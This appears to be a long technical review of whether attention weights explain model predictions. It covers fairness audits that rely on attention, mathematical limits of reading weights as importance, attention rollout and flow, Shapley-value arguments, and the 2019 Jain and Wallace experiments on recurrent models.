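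The softmax function, which makes attention weights sum to 1, could also explain the result of the comparison in step 4. Suppose the name and pronouns in a biography together have 30 percent of the attention weight and "women" has 10 percent. Deleting the name and pronouns raises the weight of "women" to about 14 percent even if the scores of the remaining words stay the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a new model on the scrubbed text, so the scores did change, and part of the rise may well reflect greater reliance on "women". But they published histograms only for gendered words. A histogram for a neutral word such as "hospital" would have shown how much of the rise was automatic.

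Even if the model did rely more on "women", that would not prove that the word is a proxy for gender. In a physician's biography, "women's health" describes the patients and is a legitimate clue to the job. De-Arteaga and colleagues also observe that "women" has non-zero weights in occupations with little or no gender gap, and conclude that using gender information does not necessarily lead to a gap. The conclusion may be true, but the non-zero weights don't support it, because softmax gives every word in every biography a non-zero weight.

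In an appendix, De-Arteaga and colleagues report giving full biographies to the model trained on scrubbed text, which had never seen the word "she". It put more weight on "she" than the model that had trained with the word. They attribute this to the word embeddings, which let a network respond to a word it did not see in training. The swap test could show whether "she" changes this model's predictions, which the attention weights cannot do.

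Most of the paper's findings do not depend on attention:

| Finding | Evidence | Depends on reading attention weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The classifiers recognise men and women at different rates | Counts of correct predictions | No |
| The gaps follow the gender balance of each occupation | Correlation across 28 occupations | No |
| Explicit gender words can change the prediction | Swap test | No |
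| Scrubbed text still contains gender information | Accuracy of a gender classifier | No |
| "Women" and "husband" are among the words most predictive of gender | Summed attention weights | Yes |
| The occupation classifier uses these words as proxies | Change in attention weights after scrubbing | Yes |
| Using gender information does not always produce a gap | Non-zero attention weights | Yes |

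De-Arteaga and colleagues' two main conclusions, that scrubbing is not enough to remove the bias and that the remaining gaps may compound existing imbalances, do not depend on the attention analysis. Their account of which words let gender influence the predictions is weaker. They could have tested it by deleting "women" and "husband" from the scrubbed biographies and counting how many predictions changed. Pruthi and colleagues later reused the biographies to study whether attention maps can mislead people.

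A large attention weight on "she" also does not show whether the word raised or lowered the score for "surgeon". A coefficient in a bag-of-words model does, because it is the amount by which adding the word changes the score if the rest of the text stays the same. *What's in a Name?* (2019) plots the coefficients of a surgeon classifier trained on the same biographies, and "she" and "her" have large negative values while "he" has a positive one. *Social Norm Bias* (2021) uses the size and sign of bag-of-words coefficients to compare how strongly different classifiers respond to gendered words such as "mother" and "husband".

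### Setting a weight to zero

In *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions*, Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) changed the attention weights and measured the effect on the predictions. Their model turns each input feature, such as a person's age or marital status, into a vector. An attention layer weights these vectors and adds them up, and two more layers turn the sum into a yes-or-no prediction. Each weight applies to one feature alone because no recurrent network mixes the features beforehand.

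One of their fairness metrics is statistical parity difference (SPD), the largest difference between any two groups in the rate of positive predictions:

$$\text{SPD} = \max_{a_i, a_j} \left| P(\hat{y}=1 \mid a=a_i) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid a=a_j) \right|$$

If a model predicts a high income for 30 percent of men and 10 percent of women, its statistical parity difference (SPD) is 0.2. To find the effect of a feature, Mehrabi and colleagues set its attention weight to zero for every person, recompute the predictions and subtract the new SPD from the old one. A positive result means the feature made the predictions less equal. They calculate the change in accuracy the same way.

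They tested the method on artificial data where they knew the right answer. In one scenario, $f_1$ is the sensitive attribute, $f_2$ is an ordinary feature and $f_3$ is random noise. $f_2$ is 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest. Whichever value $f_2$ takes, the correct label matches it with probability 0.7 and the sensitive attribute matches it with probability 0.9.

A model that copies $f_2$ would be right 70 percent of the time. Its SPD would be 0.8, because it would give a positive prediction to 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other. Removing the sensitive attribute would not make this model fairer, because the model does not use it. The trained model behaved much the same way. Setting the weight of $f_2$ to zero greatly reduced both bias and accuracy, while doing the same to $f_1$ made little difference. An auditor who checked only the weight on the sensitive attribute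 would have missed the source of the disparity.

On the US census records that Arık and Pfister also used, the method identified two columns related to gender, relationship and marital status, as sources of unfairness. Mehrabi and colleagues then set the weights of all the problematic features to zero. This reduced the SPD to 0.012 with an accuracy of 0.77, about the same as an established correction method. However, roughly three quarters of the people in these records earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be almost as accurate and would have an SPD of zero.

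They also applied the method to nurses and dentists from the biographies of De-Arteaga and colleagues. They trained a model on the full text and reduced the attention weights of gender words when making predictions. For comparison, they masked those words in the text and trained a new model. The gaps here are differences in true positive rates between men and women:

| Method | Gap for dentists | Gap for nurses | Accuracy |
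|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.047 | 0.191 | 0.958 |
| Mask gender words and retrain | 0.038 | 0.062 | 0.946 |
| Reduce attention weights of gender words | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.951 |

For nurses, the intervention removed most of the gap and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. For dentists, the gap fell by 0.027, only slightly more than the uncorrected model's standard deviation of 0.025.

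These results support a stronger conclusion than a heat map does because they measure how the predictions change when a feature's attention weight is set to zero. A heat map marks a feature with a large weight as important, even if later layers ignore its vector and setting the weight to zero would hardly change the predictions. The intervention also shows whether a feature increases or reduces inequality in the predictions, which the weight alone cannot show.

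However, Mehrabi and colleagues go back to interpreting the weights when they present examples. They highlight the three words with the largest weights in a biography and note that the corrected model uses more meaningful words, such as "R.N." for registered nurse. The correction had reduced the weights of the gender words, so those words were almost certain not to appear in the top three.

The intervention can also miss bias when features stand in for each other. Suppose a model predicts a low income whenever either the relationship column or the marital status column suggests that the person is a wife. Setting one column's attention weight to zero won't change the prediction if the other column still produces it, so testing one feature at a time would miss the effect of both.

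Setting the weight to zero may also fail to remove the feature completely, because the published algorithm reduces the chosen weights without recalculating the others. Suppose a model uses three features, the first of which is gender, and only the gender score differs between a man and a woman. Their weights might be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the man, and 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32 for the woman. Setting the first weight to zero leaves 0.3 and 0.2 for the man but 0.48 and 0.32 for the woman, so the model can still distinguish between them. The weights also no longer add up to 1, as they always did during training, so some of the change in predictions may be caused by the unfamiliar input.

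Another problem is that in a recurrent model or a transformer, information about a word has already spread to other positions before the model applies the attention weights. Deleting or swapping the word in the input avoids this, because the whole network runs on the changed text. Both kinds of test still require the researcher to know which features to change.

### Overlapping attention and a combined score

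Later studies continued to use attention as evidence, often with additional methods. *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* examines bias that arises from context rather than from an identity word. Its example is the sentence "people who bomb are not always the follower of quran". A hate-speech classifier that has learned not to rely on the word "Muslim" may still flag this sentence because of "quran". Researchers cannot easily list all such words in advance, so the study uses a second model to find them.

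The second model predicts the protected attribute, such as gender, from the same text. Both models are versions of BERT, a transformer, and a word's score is its attention summed over all layers and heads. The study takes the top-scoring words from each model and divides the number of words that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. It repeats this for lists of different lengths and computes the area under the resulting curve. A large area is supposed to mean that the main model relies on the same words that reveal the protected attribute.

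This is a version of the proxy search in *Bias in Bios* and relies on the same premise. It also lacks a control. Both models start from the same pre-trained BERT, so they may attend to similar words regardless of task. Comparison with a model trained on a task unrelated to gender would show how much overlap to expect. The study treats a value near 0.5 as a sign of little bias, but two random lists of words would give about 0.39.

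The study's own results show that this measure is only loosely tied to the predictions. In one set of models, trained to discourage any link between predictions and gender, adding a penalty for attention overlap reduced the overlap from 0.727 to 0.554 on Amazon book reviews and from 0.712 to 0.590 on online comments. However, the difference in positive predictions between men and women rose from 0.074 to 0.082 on the reviews and from 0.030 to 0.033 on the comments, while accuracy fell by three to four percentage points. The study acknowledges that its penalty cannot guarantee fair outcomes, because layers after the attention layers may still use the bias in the data.

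Jeyaraj and Delany (2024), in *An Explainable Approach to Understanding Gender Stereotype Text*, wanted to know which words lead a model to label a text as a gender stereotype. They cite several papers that found attention unreliable, as well as doubts about SHAP, and respond by combining the two. The influence of a word $w$ is its attention score divided by its SHAP value:

$$\text{Influence}(w) = \frac{\text{attention}(w)}{\text{SHAP}(w)}$$

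For the same attention score, this formula gives a higher influence score to a word that contributes less according to SHAP. If two words both have an attention score of 0.1 and their SHAP values are 0.5 and 0.01, their influence scores are 0.2 and 10, so the word with the smaller SHAP value scores fifty times higher. A negative SHAP value would also make the score negative, however strongly the word counted against the label.

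Jeyaraj and Delany took the three words with the highest influence in each text and found that adjectives and verbs were over-represented among them. They concluded that such words strongly affect whether a text suggests a gender stereotype. In their example, "She liked to bake cookies and pies all day", the top words are "she", "liked" and "bake", which fits the common idea of a stereotype. But they did not delete these words to see whether the model changed its answer, and the formula gives little reason to assume it would.

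### Attention maps without attention weights

The phrase "attention map" does not always refer to attention weights. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses "attention maps" to look for bias in image classifiers, but the classifiers are ResNets, convolutional networks that have no attention layer of the kind described here. The maps come from Grad-CAM, a gradient method. It computes how strongly the output depends on each pattern the last convolutional layer detects, then uses these values to combine the patterns' locations into one map. The arguments about softmax weights therefore do not apply to these maps, although whether any particular map is faithful remains an open question.

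Their score measures the overlap between two maps, or between a map and an outline of an object, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. They first tried it on artificial images of waterbirds and landbirds, where they could control how often the background matched the bird. When the share of training images with a matching background rose from 50 to 100 percent, the overlap between the map and the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy on the worst-performing group fell from 0.81 to 0.21. Serianni and colleagues write that the two declines are almost exactly proportional, but overlap dropped by 42 percent and accuracy by 74 percent, so the score tracks the bias but doesn't measure its size.

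Serianni and colleagues then studied CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces with labels such as "male", "eyeglasses" and "blond hair". The attention map for "eyeglasses" overlapped strongly with the map for "male", with a score of 0.86, although the two labels are only weakly correlated. The overlap could have meant the model used gender to detect glasses. To check, they trained separate gender classifiers on faces with and without glasses. When glasses were present, the map for "male" moved from the eyes to the mouth. They concluded that the original overlap did not indicate bias, because the glasses and gender classifiers both needed the area around the eyes but used different features there.

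They also changed the training data to study two hair labels, "blond hair" and "wavy hair", which have similar correlations with "male". The map for blond hair overlapped more with the map for "male". Weakening the correlation between wavy hair and gender in the training set reduced the overlap, but doing the same for blond hair left its overlap unchanged. They take this as a sign of a factor that the labels do not record. Shared location could also explain the constant overlap, as it did for the glasses. In both cases, the researchers had to retrain the models to investigate what the maps showed.

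### How well attention flags a biased prediction

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested how useful attention is for finding biased predictions. They took online comments that mention a group, such as black or white people, and had models classify each comment as toxic or not. Then they replaced the group's name with another group's and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. A large change means the model treats the groups differently in that comment. For each of 16 explanation methods, they calculated the correlation between this change and the score the method gave to the group words in the original comment.

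The results for race differed sharply between models:

| Method | Correlation on BERT | Correlation on Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient (size only) | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Deleting the word (size only) | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| KernelSHAP, a form of SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

On BERT, attention was nearly as good as deleting the word and much better than KernelSHAP, which is evidence that attention weights can help find biased predictions in some models. On Qwen3-4B, a small language model from 2025, attention was of little use, so a researcher who had validated it on BERT would have been wrong to rely on it for the newer model. Attention is also no faster than gradients on BERT. Both take under 0.03 seconds per comment, compared with about 0.33 seconds for deleting words.

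Wang and colleagues also ran a small study in which human auditors rated how much each of 48 predictions seemed to depend on racial bias. When the auditors used attention maps, their ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with the swap test, close to the best result of 0.43 for word deletion. But they rated attention the least interpretable of the six methods they saw.

To reduce bias, Wang and colleagues trained some BERT models with a penalty on the explanation scores of group words. This often made the predictions fairer, but attention became considerably worse at identifying the biased predictions that remained, especially when the penalty had applied to attention itself. Word deletion still worked well. Low attention on group words is therefore weak evidence of fairness if a developer has trained the model to produce it.

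None of the 16 methods was reliable for choosing the fairest of several models either. Running the swap test on a few hundred validation comments worked better and often took less computation than the explanations. For the language models, it ranked the candidates perfectly.

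## What the mathematics says an attention weight can and cannot show

Several objections to attention-based explanations follow from the arithmetic of a weighted sum. Two or three numbers are enough to demonstrate each one, without an experiment.

### A contribution is weight times value

Suppose an attention layer has two inputs with weights 0.9 and 0.1 and values 0.1 and 5. The weighted sum is 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.59. The second input has a tenth of the weight but supplies about 85 percent of the output. A heat map of the weights would highlight the first input.

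In a transformer the values are vectors, so their length plays the part of the 0.1 and the 5. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head as

$$y = \sum_j \alpha_j f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the vector at position $j$ after the head has transformed it. They proposed measuring the length of the whole product, $\lVert \alpha_j f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of $\alpha_j$ alone. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT puts large weights on a separator token, which marks the end of a passage and has no meaning of its own. On 992 text samples from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors were short where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it added little to the output. They also found that BERT plays down common words through the length of their vectors. A word's frequency rank had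 a correlation of 0.75 with vector length and only 0.06 with attention weight, so a heat map of the weights would miss this effect.

Length is not enough either, because vectors can cancel. Take three vectors, (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1), each with a weight of one third. The first two cancel and the output is (0, 0.33), which is entirely the third vector, yet the norm-based measure ranks the third vector last. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore include direction:

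$$c_j = \alpha_j \, \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \, \cos(o, v_j)$$

Here $v_j$ is the transformed vector, $o$ is the output, and the cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. These contributions sum to 1 and can be negative. In the example they are 0, 0 and 1. Cunningham and Muça Cirone show that some heads in the language model Llama-3.1-8B put much of their weight on the first token of the text, although that token contributes very little to the output.

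An input's contribution to the output can differ from the effect of removing it. In the example with two inputs, the first contributes only 0.09, but if it were deleted, softmax would give all the weight to the second and the output would jump from 0.59 to 5. The first input mattered because it took weight away from the second. Something similar may explain the large weights on tokens without content. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret attention to the separator as a way for a head to collect almost nothing, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that the heavily weighted tokens suppress information from the rest of the text.

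### A weight has no sign

Softmax cannot produce a negative number, so an attention weight cannot distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. Suppose a film review contains the words "dull", "superb" and "cast", with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and values of −2, 5 and 0. The weighted sum is −1 + 2 + 0 = 1, which is positive, so the classifier correctly calls the review good. But "dull" has the largest weight and would be the darkest word on a heat map, even though it counted against that answer.

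In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) set two separate requirements for a faithful explanation. The size of a score should match the importance of the input, and its sign should show whether the input supported or opposed the prediction. An explanation can meet the first requirement and fail the second, and in their tests raw attention weights were among the worst at meeting the second. The norm-based measure cannot show that an input opposed the prediction either, because a length is never negative.

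The problem grows with the number of classes. The occupation classifier in *Bias in Bios* chooses among 28 jobs but produces only one set of attention weights per biography. The heat map is therefore the same for "surgeon" and "nurse", even if a word raises one score and lowers the other.

When a linear layer directly follows the attention layer, multiplying each weighted vector by the coefficients for a class gives a signed contribution to that class, much as RETAIN does. Deeper models need a method that works back from the output. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combines gradients with relevance scores that it passes back through the network, and removes negative contributions as it does so. This produces a different map for each class, but because the negative contributions are removed, the map does not show what counted against the class.

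### Representations mix

A large attention weight on "film" may reflect information from "dull", because the vectors inside a network mix information from different words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated the extent of this mixing in BERT. They used gradients to measure how sensitive each internal vector is to each input token, and expressed each token's contribution as a share of the total. After the first of BERT's 12 layers, the token at a position had a median share of 30.6 percent in the vector at that position. After the last layer, the median share was 10.7 percent, and at 30 percent of positions another token had a larger share.

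However, the input token can usually still be identified from its vector in the last layer. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to do this, and it picked the right token out of those in the text 93 percent of the time. A vector can be identifiable as that of "film" even when most of its content comes from other words.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Both have to allow for the residual connection, through which a transformer adds a layer's input to its output, so that part of the information skips the attention step. Abnar and Zuidema treat the two parts as equal and replace each table of weights $W$ with

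$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

where $I$ is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Attention rollout then multiplies the tables of successive layers.

Consider a model with two layers and the text "dull film", where the classifier reads the final vector at "film". In layer 1, "dull" puts 0.8 of its weight on itself and 0.2 on "film", while "film" puts 0.9 on "dull" and 0.1 on itself. In layer 2, "film" puts 0.4 on "dull" and 0.6 on itself. After the correction for the residual connection, the row for "film" in layer 2 is (0.2, 0.8), and the rollout is

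$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0.10 \\ 0.45 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.54 & 0.46 \end{pmatrix}$$

In layer 2, the raw weight is larger for "film", but the rollout weight is larger for "dull", because layer 1 had already mixed much of "dull" into the vector at "film".

Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes. A word's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the final position. For "dull", 0.2 can pass through the upper "dull" position and 0.45 through "film", for a total of 0.65. For "film", the amounts are 0.1 and 0.55, also totalling 0.65.

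| Word | Raw weight in layer 2 | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| film | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

The tie is typical of flow, which spreads its scores over a set of important words without sharp distinctions, as Abnar and Zuidema note. Flow also takes a lot of computation. When the text doubles in length, rollout needs four times as much computation and flow needs sixteen times as much.

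Both methods correct only for mixing. They use the weights alone, so they ignore the length and direction of the value vectors, and their scores have no sign. They also ignore the layers between the attention layers, which transform each vector further. For simplicity, Abnar and Zuidema also averaged the heads in each layer, although equal weights in two heads apply to different values.

How much the correction helps depends on the model. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then compared the scores from raw weights, rollout and flow with the effect of blanking out each word. The mean rank correlation for raw weights was 0.69 in the first layer, where little mixing has happened, but −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. In the last layer, rollout reached 0.71 and flow 0.70. For a sentiment classifier built from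 DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and all three methods had correlations between 0.09 and 0.14 in the last layer. They also warn that both methods are biased towards the start of the text in models where each token draws only on earlier ones, as in most chatbots.

### Different weights, same output

Suppose three positions have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) all give an output of 2. The layers that follow therefore receive the same number whether the second position has most of the weight or none of it.

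Brunner and colleagues proved that this always happens in a transformer head once the text is long enough. The argument runs as follows for 128 positions and value vectors of 64 dimensions:

1. The output for one position is $aT$, where $a$ is the row of 128 weights and $T$ is a table with one transformed vector for each of the 128 positions.
2. Each of those vectors started as a value vector with 64 numbers, so $T$ has a rank of at most 64. However many columns it has, they amount to at most 64 independent ones.
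3. Adding a change $\tilde{a}$ to the weights leaves the output unaltered if $\tilde{a}T = 0$. That is at most 64 independent equations for 128 unknowns, which leaves at least 128 − 64 = 64 independent directions of change.
4. The new weights must still sum to 1, so the changes must sum to 0. This adds one equation and leaves at least 63 directions.
5. The new weights must not be negative. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough step in any of the 63 directions keeps them there.

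Infinitely many sets of valid weights therefore give exactly the same output, so every later layer also computes the same thing. The number of directions in which the weights can change without changing the output grows with the length of the text, and is at least 935 at 1,000 positions. At 64 positions or fewer, the proof does not establish any. If one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to zero, the directions still exist, but the weights may barely be able to move along them.

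Jain and Wallace found their alternative weights by searching, whereas the proof needs no search and applies to a head's exact output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, still gives non-uniqueness as the main mathematical criticism of attention maps.

One reply is that the model would never compute those other weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected on similar grounds to Jain and Wallace's search, which altered the weights separately from the rest of the network. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) supported this reply mathematically in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. A head computes its scores by multiplying queries by keys, so if keys have 64 dimensions, the table of scores has a rank of at most 64, and there are many tables of weights that the head cannot produce. For a sample of film reviews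 of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 alternatives per review that met all of Brunner and colleagues' conditions. All of them would have required a table of scores with too high a rank.

This weakens the claim that a head could easily have produced different weights. It does not prove that the actual weights are unique, because Bhardwaj and colleagues tested only randomly constructed alternatives, and the head might be able to produce others. They conclude that the weights can still be non-unique, and recommend smaller keys or larger value vectors to reduce the problem.

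The dispute is also about what non-uniqueness refutes. Anyone running the model can see which weights it used, and those weights are not wrong just because others would give the same output. Non-uniqueness does refute the inference from a large weight to a large influence, since the weight of 0.6 in the example above could have been 0 without changing the output. But the weights have to change together to keep the output the same. Changing one and rescaling the others to fit usually changes the output, so non-uniqueness does not show that a heavily weighted word was unimportant.

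Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the weights that cannot affect the output, leaving what they called effective attention. In BERT, this eliminated the large weights on the separator token in the middle layers, in agreement with the norm-based analysis. But effective attention can be hard to interpret. With the values 1, 2 and 3 and the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the effective weights are about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. They don't sum to 1, and they are proportional to the values, so the third position ranks highest even though its original weight was a third of the second position's.

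Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that non-uniqueness does not rule out attention as an explanation. If a film review contains several passages that would each justify a favourable verdict, it is no surprise that different weights lead to the same answer. Naim and Asher propose a variant called efficient attention that keeps the sum at 1, and claim to prove that its weights are never negative. This is false, because for the values −1, 0 and 1 and the weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their projection gives about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. Efficient attention does assign the same scores to any two sets of weights with the same output, but because scores can be negative, a heat map cannot always display them as shares of a total.

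### Shapley values of what?

The Shapley values behind SHAP treat the inputs as players who share a payoff. They have attractive guarantees, such as giving zero to a player who never changes the payoff and equal values to two players who always make the same difference. Scoring words by deleting them one at a time has weaker guarantees. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) point out in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that if two words play the same role and the model needs only one of them, deleting either changes nothing, so both score zero. Their Shapley values would be equal and above zero.

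Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that raw attention weights cannot have these guarantees. Shapley values must add up to the whole payoff, so the payoff would have to be the total attention. The weights a position assigns sum to 1, so each position adds exactly 1 to that total, and its Shapley value would be 1 however much attention it received. The same paper extends this argument to rollout, but concludes that attention flow can have the guarantees if the players all come from one layer and the payoff is the total flow through the network.

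The positive result has a gap, as the "dull film" example shows. Each word alone can carry a flow of 0.65, but together they can carry only 1.0, because the capacities leading to the final position add up to 1.0. "Dull" therefore adds 0.65 if it joins first and 0.35 if it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 0.5, not its flow of 0.65. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) identified this error in the proof in their paper *Attention Flows for General Transformers*. The proof assumes that words in the same layer do not compete for capacity further along, but they do.

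Ethayarajh and Jurafsky write that they compute the flow only once, for the full network. This avoids the competition, but the maximum flow of 1.0 can then be divided in many ways. "Dull" may carry anything from 0.35 to 0.65 of it, depending on the algorithm. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, report that such ties are common in practice, and add a term to the calculation that selects a single solution. Metzger and colleagues instead compute a separate flow for each word and define the payoff as the sum of these flows. This makes the flows Shapley values, a result Metzger and colleagues call trivial.

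The result is trivial because any list of scores is a set of Shapley values for the game in which a group's payoff is the sum of its members' scores. Raw attention weights would also be Shapley values if they stayed fixed when players left. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky exclude them only because, in their game, the remaining players take over an absent player's attention.

The choice of payoff matters for an explanation. SHAP uses the model's output as the payoff, whereas attention flow uses the total flow, which depends only on the attention weights. Reversing the sign of every number in a classifier's final layer would turn each "good" prediction into "bad" but leave all the flows unchanged. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the total flow does not reflect whether a prediction is correct, and recommend using flows alongside other explanations such as gradients.

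### Is changing the weights a valid intervention?

Several of the arguments above, like many experiments on attention, concern what would happen if the weights were different. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) examine this method in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, using the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation. On that account, a causal explanation should show what would have happened if things had been different, and the evidence comes from surgical interventions, which change one variable while holding the other relevant variables constant.

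Grimsley and colleagues argue that changing attention weights is not a surgical intervention, because the weights are produced by all the earlier layers, which are part of the relevant system. They conclude that experiments that scramble or delete weights do not establish what their designers thought, and that attention weights cannot causally explain a model's behaviour. They suggest that researchers look for non-causal explanations instead.

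A programmer can overwrite the attention weights, keep every hidden state as it was and run the final layer again. This is a sound way to measure the effect of the weights but a poor way to measure the effect of a word, because the word also influences the hidden states of other words. Suppose that a model classifies a review as bad when its output is negative. "Dull" has a weight of 0.3 and a value of −3, and "film" has a weight of 0.7 and a value of −2 because its hidden state has absorbed "dull". The output is −2.3. If the programmer moves the weight of "dull" to "film", the output is −2 and the review still counts as bad, which suggests that "dull" hardly matters. If the programmer deletes the word "dull" itself, the value of "film" might become 1, and the review would count as good.

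Grimsley and colleagues are therefore right that an experiment on the attention layer alone does not settle what effect a word had. But their argument would also rule out causal claims about any other component deep inside a network, which they accept when they attribute the problem to the depth of modern models. The example supports the narrower conclusion that a causal claim about words requires an intervention on the words themselves.

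### When a weight is informative

How much a reader can infer from a weight, beyond its role as a coefficient, depends on the model:

- If the vector at each position comes from one input only, the weight belongs to that input. This holds for the vectors that RETAIN adds up, for the model of Mehrabi and colleagues, and for the first layer of a transformer.
- If the vectors also have similar lengths and push the output in the same direction, ranking inputs by weight is the same as ranking them by contribution. Otherwise the weight needs multiplying by the value.
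- If everything after the attention layer is linear and no connection bypasses it, these contributions add up to the model's score, apart from any constant.
- If the text is no longer than the value vectors and those vectors are independent of one another, only one set of weights gives that output.

Under the first three conditions, a small weight limits an input's direct contribution to the score. If no value exceeds 5 in size, an input with a weight of 0.001 contributes at most 0.005, positively or negatively. An auditor could use this bound, but it leaves out the input's effect on the other inputs' weights, which caused the jump from 0.59 to 5. The only way to include that effect is to change the input and run the model again.

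## Experiments on recurrent models: the dispute of 2019

The dispute over attention as an explanation began in February 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*, by Jain and Wallace. As far as they knew, nobody had formally tested whether the words with large attention weights were responsible for a model's output. By September, four more papers had reported experiments on this question, including a reply co-written by Wiegreffe, *Attention is not not Explanation*. People on both sides had used attention as an explanation. Wallace had presented it as a source of interpretability, and Wiegreffe had helped develop CAML, the medical coding model.

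### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace argued that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights should produce different predictions. They tested whether the weights in an LSTM with one attention layer met these conditions. For comparison, they replaced the LSTM with a simpler network that processes each word separately, so no word's vector contains information from its neighbours.

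Seven of their datasets require sorting single texts into two classes. They include film reviews (IMDB and the much shorter sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, SST), news articles (AG News), posts about hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups), and hospital discharge summaries, which the model sorts by whether the patient has diabetes or by type of anaemia. The other datasets pair a text with a question (CNN news stories and bAbI's artificial puzzles) or with a second sentence that may follow from it or contradict it (SNLI).

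For every text, they ranked the words by attention weight and compared this with a ranking by gradients and a ranking by leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is deleted. Their measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. At 0.37, a little over two thirds of the pairs are in the same order. The ranges below cover the different classes in a dataset:

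| Dataset | Weights and gradients, LSTM | Weights and leave-one-out, LSTM | Weights and gradients, no LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

The attention weights agreed only modestly with either measure when the model used an LSTM, and agreement was higher on every dataset without it. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM lowered the agreement because it mixes information from different words before the attention layer assigns its weights.

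However, Kendall's τ counts all pairs of words equally, which makes it a poor test of the few words that a heat map highlights. An average IMDB review has 179 words and therefore 15,931 pairs. If only five words matter, about 94 percent of the pairs consist of two words that don't. Weights that ranked those five correctly at the top and the rest at random would have a τ of about 0.06.

Soon after the paper appeared, Wiegreffe and Pinter questioned its use of rank correlation in a blog post, according to Jain and Wiegreffe's joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023). Jain and Wallace responded by comparing gradients with leave-one-out scores. On average, these two measures agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either, by at least 0.2, except on SNLI. If attention's weaker agreement were merely due to noise from unimportant words, that noise should also have reduced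 the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores.

The response does not fully settle the matter. Gradients and leave-one-out scores could agree about the unimportant words because both measure how sensitive the same output is to each word. Jain and Wallace concede that attention might agree well with both measures about the most important words. They also acknowledge that neither measure provides a ground truth and that no one has established how high the correlation should be. In their paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter nevertheless called these experiments convincing and concentrated on the others.

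### The same prediction from different weights

Jain and Wallace next changed the weights but not the hidden states. They shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times, reran the final layer and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had a large weight before the shuffling. For example, the LSTM put a large weight on "waste" in a review that called a film a "waste of time", and gave the review a 1 percent probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights typically changed that probability by only 0.6 percentage points.

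They then searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the model's output by no more than 0.01 in text classification and 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference between weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that do not overlap. For a text of two words, changing the weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 gives a divergence of 0.37.

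For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to 0.69. In the review above, the search moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the model still gave a 1 percent probability. Jain and Wallace argue that "both waste and was cannot simultaneously be responsible". Texts whose original weights were concentrated on one word were only slightly harder to manipulate.

The main exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic. Shuffling the attention weights for these patients changed the predictions considerably, and the search for alternative weights found only ones fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these summaries are very reliable signs of diabetes, and that the model needs to give them enough weight to make the diagnosis.

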